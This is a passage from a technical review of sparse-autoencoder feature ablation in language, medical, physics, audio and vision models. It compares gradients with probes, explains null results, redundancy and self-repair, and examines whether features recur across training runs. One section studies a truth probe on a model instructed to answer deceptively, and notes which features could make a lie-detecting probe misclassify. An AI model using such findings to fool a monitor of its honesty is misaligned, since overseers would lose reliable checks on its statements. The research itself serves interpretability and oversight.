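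Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average a feature over all the tokens in the prompt. These probes seldom predicted zero, but they still overestimated the first-order effect, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. Their predictions had a different sign from the effect in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. The gap in sign accuracy is smaller in this fairer comparison, but the gradient still does better.

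The sentence about Turkey shows how a ranking based on observation can mislead. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first in a statistical search raised this to 0.353, while removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Removing the top-ranked feature moved the embedding about four times as far, but in a direction that hardly affected the answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

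Gradients are less reliable for predicting the effects of large edits. On a similar prompt about Italy, removing either of two sets of ten features lowered the probability of "Italian", although the summed gradient predictions were for a rise in both cases. Gradients were still useful for choosing which features to remove. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features for each task, either by gradient or by correlation with the output, and removed them on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect in all 28 combinations of model and task.

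### A truth probe and the features behind it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction in the layer-20 embedding, separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

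One study ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in two ways. The probe ranking is based on how closely a feature's decoder direction aligns with the probe's weights. The gradient ranking is based on how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits is to the feature's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

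The researchers removed three kinds of feature sets and counted how many answers flipped. These included "shared" features, which were near the top of both the probe and gradient rankings, and "probe-only" features, which were near the top of only the probe ranking. In the held-out test, they computed the probe and the rankings on half the statements and removed features on the other half.

| Features removed | Answers flipped, main test | Answers flipped, held-out test |
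|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The held-out gap is about 98 flipped answers against 68, out of 800, which is much narrower than the headline gap of 27% against 6%. The comparison also favours the shared features, because they had to rank highly for influence on the output to be in the set.

That selection can't be the whole explanation, since the top 16 features in the gradient ranking flipped only 5.4% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. The gradient ranking probably did badly because it ignores activations, so it can include features that seldom fire. It also ignores signs, so it can combine features whose removals cancel out. The gradient predictions in the experiments by Guo and colleagues did much better, partly because they multiply the gradient by the activation that the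 ablation removes and keep the sign.

Despite what the study's title suggests, the probe found a direction that mattered to the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which counts activation as well as direction, without using the model's answers. Removing those features flipped 17.6% of answers, and removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%. It would have been a mistake to identify the important features only by the angles between their directions and the probe's.

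The ablation also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features evidently make the model more likely to answer "True", which is a narrower role than controlling deception. The results come from one layer of one model and a single SAE.

### Physics that one output ignores and another uses

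*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that estimates the direction each neutrino came from, using data from IceCube, a detector that records flashes of light from neutrinos in the Antarctic ice. The model condenses each event into an embedding of 256 numbers, which is the only input to the output head, the small network that predicts the direction.

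One SAE feature is active on bright, clean events, which have a lot of light and few of the isolated pulses that are often noise. It separates them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC is still 0.79 among events matched for total light, number of pulses and true direction.

The direction head barely uses this feature. Removing it increased the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for matched controls. For scale, replacing the entire embedding with its average moved the predicted direction by 56°. Copying the activations of clean events into noisy ones made no difference either. The information is probably in the embedding because pretraining included estimating an event's total light from the embedding.

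Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same frozen embeddings to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean feature now had a clear effect, raising the predicted error by 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies one plus the error in degrees by about 1.36. This increase makes physical sense because dim, noisy events are harder to reconstruct. The difference between the heads appeared with all four SAEs they trained. A feature can therefore be "encoded but unused" for one output while another output depends on it.

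Another feature tends to be more active in brighter events, but it doesn't separate bright events from dim ones well and failed the tests for a specific concept. Removing it still increased the direction error by 11–15°, so ablating only the features with a high AUROC would have missed a feature that the output depends on. Raising its activation also increased the error, which suggests that the head works best when this feature is near its usual value.

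### When the measured output is a probe

Ablating a feature and then reading a trained probe, as in the ECG and EEG experiments, tests only what the probe depends on. The truth-probe experiment also measured the model's own answers. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's score by 16%, while removing 16 shared features changed it by 5%. But removing the shared features flipped about twice as many of the model's answers, so an experimenter who measured only the probe would have picked the set with less influence on them.

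The probe's score is still the right thing to measure when people use the probe itself. For instance, a company that relied on a truth probe to detect lies would want to know which features could make the probe misclassify statements.

### Using probes to choose what to ablate

Once the embeddings are saved, a new probe needs only labels and a few moments of training, so probing can easily cover many concepts. Duan and colleagues computed AUROCs for 16 diagnoses and a range of measurements, but ran ablations for four targets.

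A probe can also find information that no single feature isolates. In the neutrino model, a linear probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small ones at an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual feature passed the tests for this concept. An experimenter limited to single-feature ablations would have had no candidate feature to remove.

If a linear probe for a concept does no better than guessing, a linear readout of the same embedding probably doesn't use that concept, although nonlinear layers could use information that the probe misses.

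*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that a probe sweep takes less compute than an intervention sweep, but its results give a reason not to rely on probes alone. Probes were informative in both of the models it compares, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Editing the embedding along the probed direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but no clear effect in BAGEL.

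Gradients are a useful step between probing and ablation. Ablating 8,192 features one at a time on 1,000 recordings would take about 8.2 million runs through the later layers. Estimating the same effects with gradients takes one backward pass per recording, or 1,000 in total. An experimenter could use probes to find the layers and features that track a disorder, use gradients to estimate which of them affect the output, and then ablate the most promising ones on new patients. The ablations should also include some features with large gradient estimates and a poor AUROC, since a search based on probes alone would miss features like the one that raised the neutrino model's error by 11–15°.

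## What it means when removing a feature changes nothing

Many ablations barely change the output. Removing one feature tests only whether the output depends on that feature while everything else is still in place, so the model may still use the concept.

### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for an output on a given input if removing it alone changes the output. It is sufficient if removing the other features leaves the output unchanged. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) runs both tests on groups of features in two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. It ranks the features by how well they separate classes such as male and female voices. Deleting only the top-ranked features tests whether a classifier needs them, and deleting all the others tests whether the top-ranked ones are enough.

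Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, and both are 1.

| Removed | First activation | Second activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a feature can change nothing because another feature is also sufficient to produce the output, so neither is necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and warns that experiments that remove one cause at a time will systematically miss such causes. If the output were the smaller of the two features' activations, both features would be necessary and neither sufficient.

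A weaker backup feature hides only part of the effect of removing another feature. If the two features' activations are 1 and 0.8, removing the first lowers the output by 0.2. Without the second feature, the same removal would lower it by 1.

### Linear readouts have no hidden backups

The score of a linear readout is a weighted sum, so removing two features together lowers it by exactly the sum of their separate drops. If the output above were the average of the two activations, removing either would lower it by 0.5 and removing both would lower it by 1. In the ECG experiment, therefore, no other feature can make up for a removed one, and a drop of zero means that the removed feature contributed nothing to that score.

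Removing a feature may have almost no effect even when the score depends heavily on the concept that feature represents. If 100 features for the concept each contribute 0.03 to a logit, they contribute 3 in total, but removing any one of them changes the logit by only 0.03.

Some models spread the evidence for a label across more features than others. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven frozen audio encoders with SAEs and feature ablation in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with text, about eight features on average hold most of the evidence for a label. If they shared it equally, removing one would take away about an eighth of it. Speech encoders spread the evidence over larger sets of features, many of which respond to several unrelated things, so removing one would usually take away less. Aparin and colleagues had to remove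 19–27% of the features to erase a concept from their speech models.

The accuracy lost by removing several features together may not equal the sum of their separate losses, even when their effects on the class scores add up, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a frozen linear probe that recognises actions in videos. Removing its 50 most heavily weighted features cut accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. Removing the top 100 lowered accuracy less than removing the top 50, because some of the additional features had been pushing the probe away from the right answer.

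### Six explanations for a null result

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The output ignores the concept | Erase the concept from the whole embedding | The output still doesn't change |
| Another feature carries the concept | Remove both features together | The output changes |
| Later layers compensate | Decode a prediction right after the edit and compare it with the final one | An early drop shrinks or disappears |
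| The score is saturated | Measure logits, and weaken all the relevant features together in steps | The score stays flat at first, then falls |
| The SAE missed the relevant part | Remove the reconstruction error | The output changes |
| The feature rarely fires | Count its activations at the edited tokens | It is active at few or none of them |

Checking whether the feature is active should come first, because it takes the least work and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Averaging over all inputs can also hide an effect. A feature that lowers a logit by 2 on 1% of recordings lowers the average by only 0.02. Cho and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over positions where the feature is active, and they exclude features with fewer than five such positions.

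Removing a feature can also change nothing because the feature fires on clean inputs but not on the test inputs. When Batra and colleagues corrupted the audio, the embeddings of one Whisper model kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered to the classifier stopped firing. Removing those features on noisy recordings would change nothing, even though the classifier relies on them when the sound is clean.

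### Eight aircraft features that never changed a prediction

Sharma's aircraft experiment is a good example of a null result that depends on the measure. The classifier sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The eight features included one for the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s and one for the struts between the wings of biplanes. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 image patches where it was most active.

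As a control, Sharma also removed random features at the same locations. The table gives average drops relative to a run that used the SAE's reconstruction with no feature removed. The margin is the correct aircraft's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

| Feature removed | Locations | Drop in correct logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Strongest one | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
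| Random | Same one | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Chosen | All 49 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random | All 49 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Removing the chosen features everywhere changed no predictions, but it did affect the logit. The effect ranged from 0.012 for a feature that mostly marks fairings under the wing to 0.237 for one that marks the wings and engines of Boeing 747s. The count of changed predictions is an insensitive measure because a prediction changes only when the whole margin disappears.

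The margins were probably large. In a choice between two classes, a margin drop of 0.113 would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.47, but the average drop in probability in Sharma's experiment was below 0.001, so the classifier must have been almost certain about most of these images. Even blurring a 3 × 3 region, which lowered the margin by 4.909 on average, left most predictions unchanged.

Later layers probably didn't compensate for the removed feature here, since only average pooling and the final classifier follow the edit. Sharma attributes the lack of effect to the classifier combining evidence from many features and locations. Removing groups of related features, which Sharma suggests as future work, would test this.

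### Backups that act only after a removal

In deeper networks, later components can partly restore an output after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) studied it in GPT-2 with sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should predict "Mary".

Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help to write the correct name. The correct name originally led the other name by 2.57, and removing all three heads reduced that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals did in total.

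Such a backup is hard to find in advance. In the example with activations of 1 and 0.8, removing the second feature has no effect and the output's gradient with respect to it is zero. Both would also be true of a feature with no connection to the output. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single components of the intact model can always distinguish a backup from an unconnected feature.

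To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate head's ablation effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the main components. A backup's effect grows between the two measurements. Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads they removed first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

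The same approach would make joint ablation practical for SAE features. A dictionary of 8,192 features has about 33.5 million pairs, but once the experimenter chooses a first feature to remove, comparing every other feature's effect before and after that removal takes only about 16,000 ablations per input.

Comparing predictions at different depths shows where the recovery happens. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, removing whole layers instead of features. In TabPFN 2.5, one of these models, skipping certain layers caused a large immediate drop in performance but hardly affected the final prediction. Damage from skipping early layers usually lasted.

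Some apparent self-repair occurs without any backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales each embedding to a standard size. Suppose an embedding is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and two features each contribute 2 to the second coordinate. After rescaling to length one, the second coordinate is 0.8. Removing one feature leaves $(3, 2)$, which has a length of about 3.6, so the rescaled coordinate is 0.55. If the network had still divided by 5, the coordinate would have been 0.40. An experimenter can measure the effect of rescaling by repeating the ablation with the original scale held fixed.

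### Joint removals that do less damage than expected

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed features jointly in Geneformer, the model of gene activity. Each of eight groups contained three features, drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11 and mostly linked to the same biological process. Kendiukhov removed them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on SAE features at layer 17. The redundancy ratio for three features is

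$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where $d$ is the average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio averaged 0.59 for features from the same process, and an earlier experiment with pairs gave 0.74. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the single effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant.

A hidden backup would raise the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1. If the output is the larger of the two activations, removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If the output is the smaller of the two, removing either feature or both lowers it by 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 shows that the removals do overlapping damage, which is different from the features standing in for each other.

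Several things could cause that overlap. Removing a layer-0 feature may already weaken the related features at layers 5 and 11, so removing those as well has less effect. The measured activations also can't fall below zero. If two removals would each lower an activation from 1 to 0.2, removing both can lower it by at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Because $d$ is a standardised effect, it also need not add up even when the underlying changes do.

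The results don't rule out logical gates that require several features at once, though Kendiukhov also infers that the model has none. The smaller-of-two rule is such a gate, and it produces a ratio below 1.

### The same word in different SAEs

Whether removing a feature has an effect can depend on which SAE defined the feature. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different recipes, using features that respond to a single word. Removing these features had no significant effect in 30 of the 208 tests, and 24 of those 30 were on one small model, Gemma-3-1B. In that model, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs. Another null result comes from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only one feature to test.

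The effect of removing a feature also depends on how many features are active. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-word feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average when a TopK SAE kept 25 features per token, and by 0.036 when it kept 100. This is probably because several features share the information about a word when more are active. SAEs that use a threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features showed no such trend.

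Cho and colleagues describe the features of a third family, LlamaScope, as locally redundant. They decoded the edited layer directly into a ranking of words and counted a feature as "recovered" if its word's rank number no more than doubled, with some leeway for words near the top. They counted 96–98% of LlamaScope features as recovered, compared with 62–71% of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma-2 models.

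An unchanged rank is weak evidence of redundancy, because a word's score can fall a long way without changing its rank. A word that leads by 2 logits can lose 1.9 and still come first. The median drop in the word's final logit was 0.374 in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest median of the seven combinations of model and SAE, and 0.002 in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope. The ranking also comes from the edited layer, so later layers have had no chance to compensate. A better test would remove the feature together with the ones that supposedly replace it.

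The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, removing a feature in the first quarter of the layers lowered the final logit by 0.006 on average, compared with 0.182 in the last quarter. But early removals caused about 16 times more total disruption to predictions decoded from later layers than late ones did, presumably in part because more layers follow an early layer.

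A feature can therefore change much of the later computation without changing the final output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival doesn't depend on the boulder. In the same way, an early feature may influence a later feature that the output depends on, yet removing the early one may leave the output unchanged.

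### What the dictionary leaves out or divides up

If the relevant information is in the reconstruction error, removing features will not affect it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* treats the error as a component of the model's computation, so an experimenter can remove it just like a feature. Subtracting a random vector of the same length is a useful control, since any edit of that size might damage the output. Removing the feature and the error together is also useful, in case each can make up for the loss of the other.

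An SAE can also split one influential direction between several features. If a direction has an effect of 0.10 and the experimenter ignores effects below 0.08, splitting it into two features with effects of 0.05 makes both look irrelevant. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, suspect that this happened in Gemma-2-2B. They used gradients to estimate how many features have an influence above a fixed threshold. The number fell when they increased the dictionary from 16,384 features to 65,536, then rose in larger dictionaries. They tested only indirectly whether splitting caused the dip.

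Their largest dictionary had about a million features. Some 250,000 of them fired regularly, but only 1,427 passed the threshold. Removing a feature picked at random from such a dictionary would probably have little effect on the output. The exact count is less certain because the gradient scores correlated at only 0.36 with the effects of actual zero ablations.

### When an output really ignores a concept

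The best evidence that an output does not depend on a concept comes from erasing the concept from the whole embedding, on inputs where it is present, and finding the output unchanged. The confidence interval for the change must also be narrow. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 logits rules out any sizeable average effect, but one from −0.5 to 0.5 rules out very little.

Even then, as with the neutrino model's two heads, the conclusion applies only to the output the experimenter measured. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, removing one French feature from the language model Gemma 3 suppressed its production of French but left its comprehension intact.

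## Whether the removed feature is a stable part of the model

An ablation correctly measures the effect of subtracting a vector even if that vector isn't a unit of the model. One way to test whether it is a unit is to retrain the SAE from different random weights, which can produce a different dictionary for the same embeddings. If a feature for left bundle branch block appeared in only one of five training runs, it would be hard to argue that the ECG model itself is built from it. The ablations in *CADENCE* all use a single dictionary, so they don't show whether its features would reappear after retraining.

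### Matching the features of two runs

Features have no natural order, so feature 812 in one run is unrelated to feature 812 in another. Researchers usually pair features across runs by decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour can give two features the same partner. Suppose feature A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both are closest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other one-to-one pairing.

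Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm to compare SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (The encoder direction determines which embeddings activate the feature.) Two runs on the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, so adding features doesn't bring the runs closer to a common list.

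Features that appear in only one run are often interpretable. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run has a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So being able to interpret a feature doesn't show that it will recur in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs, matching features by decoder cosine similarity alone. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

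Removing randomly chosen stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fire a little under half as often as stable ones, but removing four times as many more than made up for that. A feature with a large ablation effect is therefore more likely to be stable, although this experiment removed features in groups and does not show this for any particular feature.

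### Repeated runs on ECGs and health records

The most direct evidence on ECG models comes from *ECG-InterpBench*, which Duan and Qiu released in July 2026. They trained 450 SAEs on its six frozen models, covering every combination of five depths, five dictionary sizes and three seeds for each model, and evaluated them on the benchmark's 49 ECG measurements. They then trained another 450 SAEs on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the hospital data used in *CADENCE*, and evaluated those on seven measurements.

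On the hospital data, the average cosine between matched features ranged from 0.293 for CSFM to 0.378 for the model ECG-FM. Matching random directions would give roughly 0.1 rather than 0, because the algorithm searches up to 256 candidates for the best match. The runs therefore agree better than chance, but their average cosine is far below the 0.7 threshold used in the language-model studies.

Two design choices may make the agreement look worse than it is. Duan and Qiu matched only the 256 most active features of each run, so a feature whose real counterpart ranked 300th was paired with a worse match. Each SAE was also trained on only about two million embeddings, counting repeats, compared with a billion in the main GPT-2 experiment. A feature for an uncommon abnormality might not be among the 256, so we can't tell from the averages whether the left bundle branch block feature in *CADENCE*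 would recur.

The benchmark's only intervention shifts five features rather than removing them. It moves them towards their average in recordings with a high value of some measurement, then checks how much the readouts for other measurements change. In CSFM, these off-target changes were about 0.9 times as large as the target change, compared with 2.1 times when Duan and Qiu moved the model's own coordinates. This is some evidence that SAE features are better units to edit than the coordinates. But only 11 of the 49 measurements qualified for the test in CSFM, and the test doesn't compare the effects of a feature with those of its match from another seed.

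The figure is similarly low for a model of health records. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs on FlatASCEND, which predicts a patient's next diagnosis, test result or drug. In one of its middle layers, 21% of features recurred across three seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the input layer, where many features detect one kind of event, 42% did.

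Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their 21% is lower than the 30% for Llama because their model is small. That seems doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller models. Part of the gap is probably due to a stricter criterion, because the 21% counts only features that matched across all three runs instead of two. If matches in different runs were independent, a feature with a 46% chance of recurring in each of two other runs would recur in both 21% of the time.

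They also removed or weakened features for a high INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, to see whether the model would still simulate the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. In all four experiments, the change was within the range that random sets of features produced. The experiments therefore did not demonstrate an effect of these features, which also have, on average, little chance of reappearing in another run.

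### Why subspaces agree better than features

Two runs can find the same region of embedding space and divide it up differently. Suppose part of an embedding lies in a plane and equals $(1, 2)$ there. Run A describes the plane with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and run B with $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both rebuild the embedding perfectly:

$$1\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) = 2\,(0.8, 0.6) + 1\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).$$

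Suppose a readout's score is the first coordinate. Removing A's first feature lowers the score by 1. Removing its match in run B lowers the score by 1.6, even though the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, enough to count as the same feature. Removing both of a run's features lowers the score by 1 in either run. The effect of removing the whole plane is therefore reproducible, but the effect of removing one feature depends on how the run happened to divide the plane.

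Real dictionaries show the same pattern. In the ECG benchmark, the subspaces spanned by the selected features have overlaps of 0.70–0.78 on the hospital data, where 1 is complete agreement. CSFM has the highest overlap of the six models even though its single features match worst. By the usual formula, two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would already overlap by a third, so the agreement is real but less striking than it looks. (Comparing whole dictionaries would be pointless, because thousands of features normally span all 768 dimensions.)

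Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave each of 80 features a random direction and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every training run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable, but the experiment doesn't show that crowding explains every unstable feature in a language model.

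### When the match does not do the same thing

Decoder cosine also says nothing about when a feature fires. In November 2026, Li tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by ablating a feature, separately ablating its match from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error is

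$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in exactly the right way but half as much just passes. If the two changes are equally large, they need a cosine of at least 0.875.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

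| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs that pass | With up to 8 features as the replacement | With a weighted sum of all features | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 | 58% |

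The pairs are very unlikely to have passed by chance. No pair passed when the other SAE had random decoder directions, and only one of 5,120 passed when Li trained the other SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the real embeddings.

The usual criterion for matching features, encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, was necessary but too lenient. Every pair whose ablation carried over met it, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, the ablation did not carry over for 208 of the 512 pairs that met it. Matching by cosines alone would have counted 20% of the pairs as the same feature, when the ablation carried over for only 12%.

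A short formula shows what the decoder cosine leaves out. At the edited layer itself, the error between the two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how well the two activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two ECG features have nearly the same direction ($c = 0.98$) and equal strength ($r = 1$), but one fires in every beat and the other mainly in premature beats, so that $\rho = 0.6$. The error is $2 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.6 = 0.82$, far above the limit. Since $c$ and $\rho$ affect the error equally, a study should compare the features' activations as well as their directions.

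Li found that this error correctly predicted the full test's outcome for about 99% of pairs, and that computing it took about a hundredth of the extra time at layer 6 of DINOv2. A few pairs passed this check but failed the full test. Even on new images, one of them had a low error at the edited layer (0.178) but a high one at the output (0.451), so later layers can magnify a small disagreement.

Li tested whether several features from the other run could together reproduce the effect of one, both by combining up to eight of them and by fitting a weighted sum of them all. Neither method helped much, as the table shows. Among pairs with weak matches, the weighted sum reproduced the effect for at most 11 in any setting.

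The plane example suggests how this can be true even if the subspaces agree. For the embedding $(1, 2)$, adding the contributions of B's first and second features with weights 0.4 and −0.6 reproduces A's first feature. For $(1, 1)$, the weights must be 0.57 and −3, so no fixed combination works for every input. Agreement between subspaces therefore supports a claim about removing the whole subspace, but not a claim about one of its features.

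### How features split and combine

Matching features gets harder when two dictionaries differ in size. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured feature splitting in public SAEs for the Gemma models. A detector for words that begin with L improved clearly when it could use two features instead of one, a sign that the concept had split, while a similar detector for N hardly improved.

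Feature splitting changes what an ablation measures. Suppose a small ECG dictionary has one feature for wide QRS complexes, while a larger one has separate features for those caused by bundle branch block and those caused by a pacemaker. Removing the small dictionary's feature lowers the wide-QRS score in both groups of patients, while removing either of the larger dictionary's features lowers it in only one. Both results are correct, so the meaning of a claim about "the wide-QRS feature" depends on which dictionary was used.

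*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found features in larger SAEs that combine several features of a smaller one, so a larger dictionary is not simply a more detailed version of a smaller one. There may be no dictionary size at which the features become the model's basic units.

In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature fires instead. A feature for words beginning with L might not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. Removing the L feature would then have no effect on "lion", even if the model uses the word's first letter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with the rate increasing as dictionaries get larger and sparser.

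Absorption is probably not the main reason that runs disagree. It becomes more common as dictionaries get sparser, but Paulo and Belrose found that sparser dictionaries agree more across seeds.

### Partly random dictionaries

Successful edits are weaker evidence for a dictionary than they appear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with SAEs whose parts they had kept random or nearly random. The task was to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone. For example, they replaced the values of some features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

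Normal SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.73. That constraint still allows a good deal of learning, since a unit vector can have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. With fixed random directions, the score fell to 0.57–0.62. Fully training the directions therefore helps compared with leaving them random, but most of the score doesn't depend on it.

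The task also lets a trained mask choose any combination of features. With 73,728 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, many combinations can produce a useful edit, whether or not any single direction is meaningful in the model. A single-feature ablation doesn't allow such combinations, so this result does not show that random features would pass an ablation test. But a good editing score does not replace a test of whether individual features recur.

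Retraining the SAE with different seeds is a better check than scoring its features for interpretability. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features still got high interpretability scores, but very few recurred across seeds.

### Tests with known true features

With artificial data, researchers can check an SAE's features against the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues built embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the BatchTopK type that the ECG studies use, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered the most, at 43%. The true features occurred independently, unlike real ones, but the bias towards common features is worrying for medical models, where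 the feature of interest is often rare.

Removing a recovered feature may have no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. In a good SAE, each of the 22 had a matching feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of these features never fired in 500 trials with their input present, so removing them changed nothing. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 inputs had a matching feature, and three of those features never fired.

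All five inert matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999 and were inert because of their sign. The network had stored some pairs of inputs along opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair, and since activations can't be negative, that feature fires for only one of the two inputs. Bal ignored the sign when matching, so the feature counted as a recovery of both. A matching rule that keeps the sign, like those of Li and Duan and Qiu, would have rejected the inert matches.

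Among matches that fired, those with higher cosine similarity tended to give more selective ablations. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one, so cosine similarity was less reliable in the SAE that most needed checking.

### What a claim about a numbered feature needs

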